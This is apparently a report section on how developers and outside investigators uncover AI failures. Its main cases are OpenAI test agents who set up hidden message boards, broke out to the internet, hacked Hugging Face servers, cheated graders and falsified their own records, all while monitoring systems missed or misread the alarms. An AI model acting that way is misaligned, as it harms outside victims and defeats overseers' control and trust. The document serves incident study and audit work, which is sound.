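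Relying on translation works best when the failure is still obvious in the translated text, as instructions for a crime usually are, but many failures are harder to spot. A good translation of Bing's answers would have preserved the wrong election date and the invented scandal without showing that either was false. An investigator can easily look up the date, but must search the local press to be confident that the scandal never happened.

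Idioms cause a different problem, because extremists often use phrases that seem harmless to anyone who doesn't know their history, and a literal translation removes the allusion. The institutes ran into a milder version of this in their joint exercise, and recommended adapting test prompts to the local culture as well as translating them.

A translated test can also leave out questions that matter under local law. Displaying a Nazi slogan in public is generally a crime in Germany but lawful in the United States. Americans writing test prompts might not think to check whether a chatbot helps people do this, and even a flawless German translation of their prompts would have the same gap.

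Letting an AI model do all the marking is also unsafe. In the joint exercise, both people and a language model judged the answers, and the model's reliability varied between languages. If the judging model is weakest in the same languages as the system it is judging, it may miss the failures that the investigators are looking for.

Models have improved considerably since most of these studies, so human speakers are probably needed less for their grammar and vocabulary than they were, and more for knowing what to ask and judging whether an answer is misleading. A small group can sensibly use software to search and test in many languages, and save its speakers' time for choosing the questions and checking what the group plans to publish. The speakers should also check a random sample of the answers the software passed as harmless, since otherwise nobody would notice what it missed.

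## Why do well-funded developers miss failures that outsiders find?

The outsiders who found the German wiki had only an internet connection and a few weeks to spare, while OpenAI had the logs, the agents' reasoning and a security team. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same summer, after OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times.

### The Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI

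According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 12 May 2026 needed a protein database that it could not reach. It left a note on Artifactory, the company's internal server for software packages, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day, and the agents soon had a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had gone online without permission.

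The second sign came on 27 June, when on-call staff traced a security alarm to the message board but let the test continue. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, but responders discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents had used the server so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

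By the end of the next day the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names. On 11 July they tricked Hugging Face's servers into revealing login details, and by 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of its data-processing servers. An early account, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), dates the hack to 9 July, two days before the first intrusion in OpenAI's final timeline. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that around 700 agents took part.

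Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alarm at OpenAI flagged agents' activity inside the company's own systems that had not contributed to the attack. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, nine days after the first intrusion, the two companies compared their records and saw that they were probably investigating the same incident.

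OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton gave Hugging Face more of the credit, telling a security conference that staff had not realised the agents had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's alarm led to the credentials and Hugging Face's records showed what the agents had done with them. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* goes too far in claiming that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had ever found a break-out through automated detection. OpenAI's tools raised the alarm on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, although people misjudged what the first two alarms meant.

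### Alarms for the wrong problem

OpenAI had designed its network controls around the threats it understood at the time, such as an agent connecting to a forbidden website. It had not planned for agents in separate tests to leave one another messages on a package server. The agents didn't need to hack anything to use the first message board, because OpenAI had given them a shared login for fetching packages. An alarm for break-ins could not have detected this authorized login as a threat. The alarm of 27 June went off because the agents were also probing the network for machines to connect to, as a human intruder would.

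Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that many agents turned to cheating because they were failing to solve the tasks honestly.

The agents' chain of thought would have been more revealing than their network traffic, but OpenAI had mostly been monitoring chains of thought in coding agents. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about trying to deceive the automated graders. But catching this breach is an easy test, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. We don't know how well it would do on a failure nobody has seen before.

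### Warnings in different hands

By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen the message board, the unauthorised internet access and the takeover of the server. But these observations were spread across three groups of people and six weeks, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant.

OpenAI's division of labour probably contributed. The company has since acknowledged that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its usual safety or security categories. A security engineer who finds a compromised server will naturally repair it, and OpenAI's engineers did so quickly. An alignment researcher might have considered the agents' message board the more important discovery. The repair did not change the agents' habit of looking for ways to communicate. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks when the first board existed,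 and the agents built another one.

A small group is less likely to lose a warning between teams, since the same few people collect the evidence, read it and argue about it. But the four wiki researchers had far less to read than OpenAI did, and nobody expected them to keep a research programme running, so they might not have coped any better with OpenAI's alarms.

OpenAI has changed its rule for severe alerts and now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This would have made pausing the default for the on-call staff of 27 June, who apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

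### Damage on other people's computers

A developer mostly monitors its own systems, but an escaped agent does its damage elsewhere. OpenAI saw agents misbehaving but couldn't see what they had done to Hugging Face, which had noticed an attack but couldn't tell who was behind it. The German wiki's moderator saw a flood of strange edits and had no obvious reason to call an AI company.

A supplier can also be at fault. In all three of Anthropic's incidents, a contractor called Irregular had mistakenly given the models internet access during tests. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta reported that one of its models had broken into a real company after Irregular made the same kind of mistake. A developer that reviewed only its own tests would not have learned that a competitor had the same problem.

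Outsiders have the clearest advantage when a failure has effects that the developer cannot see. Hugging Face was a victim with private logs, unlike a volunteer searching the web, but both can see such effects. It is unclear how much longer OpenAI would have taken without Hugging Face's help. The alarm of 19 July would probably have led OpenAI's staff to the stolen credentials anyway, but they might have needed much longer to work out how the agents had used them.

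### Reasons not to look or tell

Months before the break-outs, two employees warned senior executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), based on messages its reporters had seen, adds that executives wanted the tests to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI later admitted that it had neglected the monitoring of models under test, although it would be unfair to treat every ignored email as negligence, since large companies receive many warnings that come to nothing.

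Legal risk may have been another reason. Reuters' sources said legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider inquiry, but OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. The company also defended its overall conduct, citing the outside experts it had brought in and the incidents it had made public, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*.

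That summer, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records, so a lawyer could reasonably have worried about what a wider search would turn up. But outside lawyers had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, which ended in a detailed public report, so OpenAI's legal advisers evidently did not oppose all inquiry. The only public evidence is unnamed sources and a company's denial, which is not enough to settle the matter.

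Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, which examined the attack on terms OpenAI set. Korbak claims that OpenAI's stated reason was how Korbak communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

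Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three wrote in a joint letter that the company's statements were making current employees afraid to speak up. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees respond to what they think happened. But the dismissals came months after the missed warnings, so they can't explain why those warnings were missed, though they may affect whether staff report the next one.

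### Scale, diversity and independence

OpenAI's mistakes don't show that outsiders would generally do better. The best-known general argument that outsiders add something is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested. The report argues that independent evaluators offer scale, diversity and independence that developers and their contractors lack.

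Their argument about scale is that thousands of people are willing to test AI systems, far more than any developer employs to do it. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. OpenAI has since used automated methods to review millions of its models' past runs, more than any crowd of volunteers could read. Jackson and Ford note that even METR's small team had to rely on Sol, an OpenAI model that had been involved in the attack, to get through the material. Having many investigators still helps when they search in different places or languages, but it helps less when they all follow the same lead. Most of the investigators who followed up the wiki report found the same core of websites.

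The argument from diversity has better support, though its strength depends on the type of failure. Joy Buolamwini began testing face-analysis software after it failed on her photograph, and recognising extremist ideas in a chatbot's polite answers required knowledge of Norwegian politics. But the wiki researchers were not far removed from AI companies, and one had co-written a well-known forecast about AI. They succeeded because they looked at old public websites while OpenAI was looking at its own servers. Bommasani and colleagues include institutional and disciplinary diversity in their argument, and these probably matter more than demographic diversity for finding escaped agents.

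Independence matters more for publishing a failure than for finding it. OpenAI appears to have known about the wiki for weeks, and the public learned of it from people who did not need the company's permission. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the energy industry, where companies knew more about how fossil fuels affect the climate than they told policymakers. However, independent investigators usually have less access, and they are not necessarily neutral, since a campaign group or safety nonprofit may have its own reasons to want a dramatic finding.

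### Why blind spots matter more than skill

Suppose an AI system has 100 failures and the developer's staff catch 90 of them. If an outside group finds five of the ten that the staff missed, it has found only a twentieth of the total but halved the number that remain undetected. A group that instead found 50 failures the staff already knew about would leave all ten undetected.

An outsider's value therefore depends on how likely they are to find a failure that the insiders have missed. An outsider who found a random 5% of all failures would, on average, find half a failure among the ten that the staff missed. The first group found ten times as many because it searched in the staff's blind spot. For the same reason, a developer that already has 50 good testers may gain more from one person with a different kind of evidence than from ten more testers like them.

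This calculation treats all failures as equally serious, though they aren't. It also counts only failures that are new to the developer. If the developer had kept the 50 known failures secret, the second group would have told the public a great deal.

### Estimating how many failures nobody has found

In practice, nobody knows how many failures there are. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, so they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

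The formula is N = n1 × n2 / m, where N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the numbers found by each team, and m is the number found by both. As an invented example, suppose one team finds 18 websites that agents have used and another finds 12, with six in common. The estimated total is 18 × 12 / 6 = 36. The teams have found 24 different sites, so there are about 12 that neither team has found.

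The method relies on several assumptions:

- The set of sites stays the same during both searches. If agents keep moving to new sites, there is no fixed total to estimate.
- The teams search independently. If both start from the same published data, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the web between them, they will overlap too little and it will be too high.
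- The sites are about equally easy to find. Otherwise both teams will find the easy ones, and the estimate will again be too low.
- The teams can tell which finds are genuine and which are the same. A false find makes a team's list longer without adding to the overlap, so the estimate rises.

With small numbers, a small change in the overlap also changes the estimate a lot. If the teams had four sites in common, the estimate would be 54, and with eight it would be 27.

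The formula can't be applied to the published counts from investigators who searched for more sites after the wiki report. Many of the searches started from the same data, and some counts cover only sites that nobody had disclosed before, which excludes the overlap. A list that credits each site only to its first finder also excludes it, so m is zero and the formula has no answer. Investigators who want to use the method need to publish everything they found, including sites that somebody else reported first.

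Comparing outsiders' finds with a developer's own list would be more informative. The developer would search its logs and the outsiders would search the web, so the two searches would be closer to independent, though not fully, because a site with thousands of agent posts is easier to find either way.

### What Anthropic found by itself

Anthropic's reviews are good evidence that insiders can find failures that outsiders don't. Its July search found three break-ins, none of which had been publicly reported by an outside investigator. Reporting them would have been difficult for outsiders because the clearest evidence was in Anthropic's private transcripts.

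Anthropic began searching its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Some of Anthropic's transcripts had been on file for months, but the company had lacked a reason to search them. Outsiders can supply such a reason even without access to a company's records.

In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. The tip reached the website but was marked as spam. An outsider may therefore hold evidence of a failure without recognising it.

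### Searches and fixes that nobody publishes

The public record is a poor guide to how often developers and outsiders succeed, because outsiders' successes are much easier to see than their failures. A volunteer who spends a month searching old forums and finds nothing will rarely write a report about it, and no newspaper would cover one.

Developers' successes are hard to see because an engineer who fixes a problem before release usually has no reason to announce it. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Few of these fixes made the news. In the earlier example, suppose the developer published five of the 90 failures its staff caught, and the outside group published all five it found. A reader who saw five from each might conclude that the two were equally good at finding failures, although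 the staff had found 18 times as many.

Failures that developers withhold create a bias in the other direction. The public learns of them only if an outsider or a leaker reveals them, and some presumably never come out. For a fair comparison, developers would need to publish how many failures they found and who noticed each one first. Investigators would also need to record their searches before they know the results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

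## How often are outside investigators wrong, and who checks them?

Nobody knows how often outside investigators are wrong, because no one keeps a register of their findings and how each turned out, and developers confirm or rebut only some. The best-known investigations have mostly been right about whether something happened, but they are well known partly for that reason. For example, Apple confirmed the flaw that Citizen Lab had found, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents on the German wiki were its own.

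An error rate would also be hard to define. Some mistakes are factual, such as Bellingcat's error about the number on a missile launcher. More often, an investigator reports a correct figure that means less than readers think because of the questions asked or how the results were counted.

### Russian propaganda in chatbots

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. The network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories. NewsGuard thought the network's operators were "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with false claims so that chatbots would pick them up in training or through search engines.

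*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory about five weeks later and found a much lower rate. The researchers put each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and marked all 416 answers by hand. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim.

Most of the gap could come from the choice of questions. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims, asking about each one as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as a propagandist who wanted help spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues took only five of their prompts from NewsGuard. Three others were about claims that the press had widely debunked, and five were about obscure details in Pravda stories. Both rates could therefore be accurate, but neither measures how often ordinary users get false answers.

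The 5% is also less precise than a sample of 416 would usually give. Three of the four chatbots answered nearly the same way each time a prompt was repeated, so the repeats added little information about how they would handle different questions. Gemini was less consistent and produced about two-thirds of the false answers. A different set of 13 prompts could easily have given a rate of 2% or 10%, and the researchers call their study preliminary.

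Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published very little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic may find only a Pravda article. In their test, all 34 answers that cited a Pravda website were replies to NewsGuard's prompts or to the prompts about obscure details. None were about the widely debunked claims. If the network had groomed the chatbots successfully, its websites should have turned up across all kinds of prompt. Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim, though about ten others presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

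This is fairly good evidence that the chatbots cited Pravda for lack of anything better, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign. The researchers point out that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so it is probably not aiming at data voids. But NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* puts the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles, and at that volume it will fill many voids even if it isn't aiming at them.

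NewsGuard defends its loaded prompts as deliberate. Some people go to chatbots to confirm what they already believe, and propagandists use them to write false stories. This is a good reason to include such prompts, but a weaker reason to combine their results with those from neutral questions in a single headline rate.

NewsGuard argues that a test repeated weeks later will give different results, because companies update their chatbots and reliable reporting on a false claim appears over time. That is true, but it also means that other people can check NewsGuard's figure only from the original prompts and answers, not by repeating the test. NewsGuard offers prompts to researchers who ask, whereas Alyukov and colleagues put all their materials in a public archive. They also accuse NewsGuard of including in its 33% figure some answers that had warned the user about the false claim. This is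 their most serious objection, because it would make the figure wrong even by NewsGuard's own criteria.

NewsGuard normally publishes an average for all the chatbots because it considers the problem industry-wide. The smaller study suggests that this average can hide differences between chatbots, since Gemini did clearly worse than the other three. Averages are more useful for tracking changes over time. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's rate for ten chatbots rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Some of this rise may be due to harder questions, because NewsGuard tests whichever false claims are spreading that month.

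### A test of voting information

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of seven AI services. The consultancy Dewey Square Group used common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, which makes it hard to accuse the testers of loading them.

In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date in an October sample. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into going to vote on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The project had collected 151,872 answers by then, but these rates come from a smaller sample whose size isn't in Gardner's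 announcement.

Anthropic objected that the testers might not have been using Claude as voters do. They had done part of the research through an API, which lets other software send questions directly to a model. Claude's website adds instructions and safeguards to the same model, and Anthropic said that some of these may have been inactive in the test. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of a report by the American broadcaster NPR.

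The objection is reasonable in principle. Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently changed the website's default instructions to improve answers to people who ask for voting advice, and a test through the API could miss a change like that. But Anthropic said only that the safeguards "may" have been off, and did not show that the website gave better answers. The testers described their comparison as internal, so readers can't tell how many questions it covered. Either side could easily have settled the matter by asking the website and the API the same few hundred questions on the same day and publishing the answers. Until one of them does, the one-in-three figure is decent evidence about Claude's model and weaker evidence about the website.

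NPR also ran a small test in which its reporters posed as three voters in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After the reporters said they were in a hurry, or pressed once or twice more, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that few people use ChatGPT this way. That may be so, but the reporters applied very mild pressure. Their test shows that the refusals were easy to get around, which is useful to know even though it didn't measure how many voters did so.

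### Fake polls and forged posts

An investigator can ask fair questions about the right product and still go wrong because somebody has tampered with the evidence. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Wedgewood Polls published election polls that it had made up, and several well-known websites that collect polls included them. One of these sites, FiftyPlusOne, obtained the firm's raw data, found problems and asked for comment. Wedgewood admitted the fraud on 20 October.

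Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) then searched the chatbot answers it had stored since July. Its *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) counts 869 answers that quoted a Wedgewood poll, across 15 of the project's 63 races. The chatbots had usually copied the numbers from respectable polling websites. Anyone who checked the answers against those websites before 20 October would have marked them correct, and the error was discovered only because FiftyPlusOne checked the original data.

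Investigators who look for AI agents have a similar problem, because anyone can write on an open wiki. The wiki report gave forgers thousands of real posts to copy, so a similar post made after it could come from an agent, a prankster or another investigator. People have already written in places that agents use. In the Tencent case, for example, an unknown person left a note in the inbox.

Even a post that really came from an agent may carry a false name, since collusion.wiki describes agents impersonating the wiki's moderators. Timestamps are more reliable than names, as long as the website's software records them and someone has saved a copy. The wiki researchers published their copy on 4 September, so anyone can see which posts existed by then. To protect people's privacy, they left out nearly everything they took to be human activity, so readers can't use the copy alone to check whether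 the researchers separated people from agents correctly. This gap is small because people had hardly used the wiki for years.

Many of the later finds are less certain. Two days after the wiki report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) of further message boards "scattered across the internet", relying on a social media post. The general claim turned out to be right, but most of the volunteers' smaller finds still lack independent confirmation. It would be sensible to treat a site with two or three suspicious posts as a lead until its owner has checked the records.

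Owners can do this well when they have the staff. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own sites and in October published a list of edits that it attributed to OpenAI's agents. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents had also tried to use a citation tool and a public note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites. The foundation could be confident that this activity had happened on its servers, but it was more careful about who was responsible, and described some of the agents that had taken notes as only "likely" OpenAI's.

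### Two correct answers about COMPAS

An instructive dispute began in 2016 over an outside investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Journalists at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants.

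Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

The two sides were using different measures, and a short formula connects them. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set it out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

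- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program labels high risk. ProPublica relied mainly on this measure.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend. Northpointe relied on this one.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people who reoffend but whom the program labels low risk.

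The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly labels pN × (1−FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two numbers gives the number of people wrongly labelled high risk, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose there are two groups of 600 people. Half of group A reoffend, compared with 40% of group B. In both groups, 60% of the people the program flags as likely to reoffend do so, and the program fails to flag 35% of those who reoffend.

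| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| People who do not reoffend | 300 | 360 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 195 | 156 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 130 | 104 |
| PPV | 195 of 325 = 60% | 156 of 260 = 60% |
| FPR | 130 of 300 = 43% | 104 of 360 = 29% |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, as Northpointe said of COMPAS. Yet people in group A who would not have reoffended are much more likely to get that label than their counterparts in the other group, as ProPublica said of Black defendants. When base rates differ, a program that makes mistakes can't have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups. Its designers could equalise the false positive rates, but then at least one of the other two measures would differ.

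So both sides' figures could be right. They disagreed about which kind of fairness matters more, and more data would not settle that. A judge interpreting a score has reason to care about PPV, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The formula doesn't explain why the base rates differ. ProPublica counted new charges, which depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

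ProPublica did make a separate mistake, which was found because it had published its data. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein showed that the journalists had applied their two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. The error raised the overall reoffending rate in their data from about 36% to 45%, but it barely changed the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

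The results of chatbot tests also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of voting answers in another study were incomplete or outdated, which is a looser standard for failure than being wrong. Much of the difference between the 90% figure and IFPG's 5.9% comes from what the researchers counted as a failure, so the two figures don't necessarily mean that they disagree about the chatbots.

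### Which checks help?

No organisation is responsible for checking outside investigators. Other outsiders and the developers being criticised do most of the checking. A developer is usually the best informed critic and also the one with the most to gain from finding a mistake, so its objections are worth considering but need evidence too.

Publishing the data did the most good in these disputes. It let Barenstein find ProPublica's mistake three years later without asking permission. Sharing prompts on request, as NewsGuard does, is better than nothing, but it lets the investigators decide who may check them. A full record of a chatbot test would include the prompts, the answers, the rules for marking them, the date, and whether the testers used the website or the API. Investigators sometimes have good reason to withhold parts of the record, such as personal information or instructions for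 an attack. They can still show all of it to another group and let that group report whether the conclusions hold.

Saved copies of chatbot answers let investigators correct conclusions that seemed sound at the time. IFPG could measure the effect of the fake polls within two days because it had kept the chatbot answers it collected earlier. Researchers can't count on recreating such answers later, because the maker may have changed the chatbot by the time anyone raises a question.

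Asking the subject for comment before publication also exposes mistakes. FiftyPlusOne's questions led to Wedgewood's confession, and NPR's led Anthropic to make its point about the API. A developer could use the notice to delete evidence or prepare a misleading reply, so investigators should save everything first. They don't need to hand over the whole report. Sending OpenAI a list of the main factual claims a day or two ahead might have resolved most of its complaint that it could not review the wiki report.

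Replication works best when the second team changes one thing at a time. Alyukov and colleagues changed the prompts, the chatbots and the date all at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the lower rate. Several groups tested chatbots on the 2026 midterms, including ISD, a research organisation that put 400 prompts to each of six models. If such groups shared even 50 questions, each could see whether its marking was unusually strict.

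Investigators should also separate what they found from what they infer. Cable and colleagues do this by grading their evidence, so a reader can doubt the weaker findings and still accept the stronger ones. People are often less careful on social media. Sydney Von Arx, one of the wiki researchers, wrote there that the Hugging Face hack would probably not have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. This is plausible, but no one can test it with the public data.

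Finally, investigators should correct mistakes quickly and say what they changed. NPR quoted Tim Chambers on the chatbots' answers and said he worked for IFPG. It corrected his employer to Dewey Square Group, the firm that had carried out the test. The mistake was small, but readers could learn from the correction that Chambers was commenting on a subject his own firm had been paid to study.

Developers' claims about their own systems need the same checks, as IBM's flattering error rate for its face software showed. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) states that its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources and that misuse was rare. Both claims could be true even if Claude often got deadlines wrong, since a chatbot can link to an official website and still misquote it.

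Anthropic's figures also depend on the choice of measure. It told NPR that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations during one week of September. It later reported that more than 5% of conversations on Claude's website on Election Day were about elections or voting. The figures are compatible, because they cover different dates and the second includes every kind of election question, but only the second makes the subject seem important. Outsiders can't verify either figure, because only Anthropic can sample its users' conversations.

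## What access do independent auditors need?

An audit examines a system or company against stated questions or standards and ends in published conclusions. The developer usually holds most of the evidence, so it largely decides how much an auditor can learn. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research study its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Their inquiry is the fullest recent example of what outsiders can do with a developer's records.

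### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them to misbehave. METR had already proposed questions like the first six for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July.

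For the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and part of the agents' message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, but they did not get the full copy of the board until late on their final day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back in early August. On the second visit, they found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at about 30%. For the third visit, in mid-August, it provided about 1,200 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

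To check whether this larger set was nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They traced 93 to a specific action and another six to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. With a sample of this size, agents outside the set could still have written about 5% of the messages, but many more messages would have gone untraced if the set had left out most of the activity. The check assumes that the copy of the board, which also came from OpenAI, was complete.

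The investigators learned only on the third visit, from the extra data, that agents had managed to falsify parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples they found were all small experiments, but an earlier automated search for deception had missed them. If OpenAI had stopped at the two days it originally planned, the published account would have omitted this finding.

METR and OpenAI published their reports simultaneously on 26 August. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew, while METR's went much further into how the agents had behaved. The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board, not all of whom joined the attack. Agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended, but they mainly wanted to learn how the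 test was scored, and some risked failing their own tasks to help others. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none did. Without the agents' chain of thought, an outsider would have struggled to tell deliberate rule-breaking from confusion about the rules.

### What the investigators could not settle

The inquiry did not establish why the agents behaved as they did. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. With the model, the investigators could have changed one condition at a time, such as removing the impossible tasks to see whether the agents still looked for ways to cheat.

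The agreed questions also did not cover how training might have caused the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this. The questions left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another one.

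Several OpenAI researchers told the team that the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. METR's report mentions this in a footnote, but whether the attack was part of a broader pattern was also outside the investigation's scope. Agents began posting on the German wiki in May too. Investigators free to follow the lead might have found the wiki before the volunteers published, although OpenAI regards the two episodes as unrelated.

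The team also had far too little time to read the material without help, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. It used AI assistants that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. The assistants wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that took a while to notice and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR did not catch Sol lying, but could not rule it out. More time on site would have made it easier to check the assistants' analysis by hand.

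OpenAI's right to remove non-public information affected readers more than it did the investigators. The team sent OpenAI a private draft with more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the main model. METR's report marks the important redactions and states that no others mattered to its conclusions.

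### Was it a good precedent?

METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent", and there is a reasonable case for that. No law required OpenAI to invite anyone. It provided more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let the team speak in some depth with nine researchers, and supplied more data after complaints that some was missing. It also agreed from the start that METR could describe the main terms, so readers can judge the limits. OpenAI let the findings appear even though they were unflattering to the company.

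Critics object mainly to how much control OpenAI kept. A company that chooses the dates and can remove text may get credit for an independent investigation without facing the most awkward questions. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, acknowledges that voluntary inquiries like this one produced concrete lessons but says their narrow scope left important questions unanswered.

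METR's own account supports part of this criticism. METR admitted that wanting future cooperation had affected its drafting, and reported that OpenAI's comments had led to changes in emphasis and tone. Few auditors would admit to such pressure, but METR does not identify the affected passages, so readers cannot correct for the influence.

The inquiry is a better model for what investigators should see than for who should be in charge. METR evidently also wants more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, broke out of tests or faked results. For the worst incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse the training data.

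### What each kind of access can reveal

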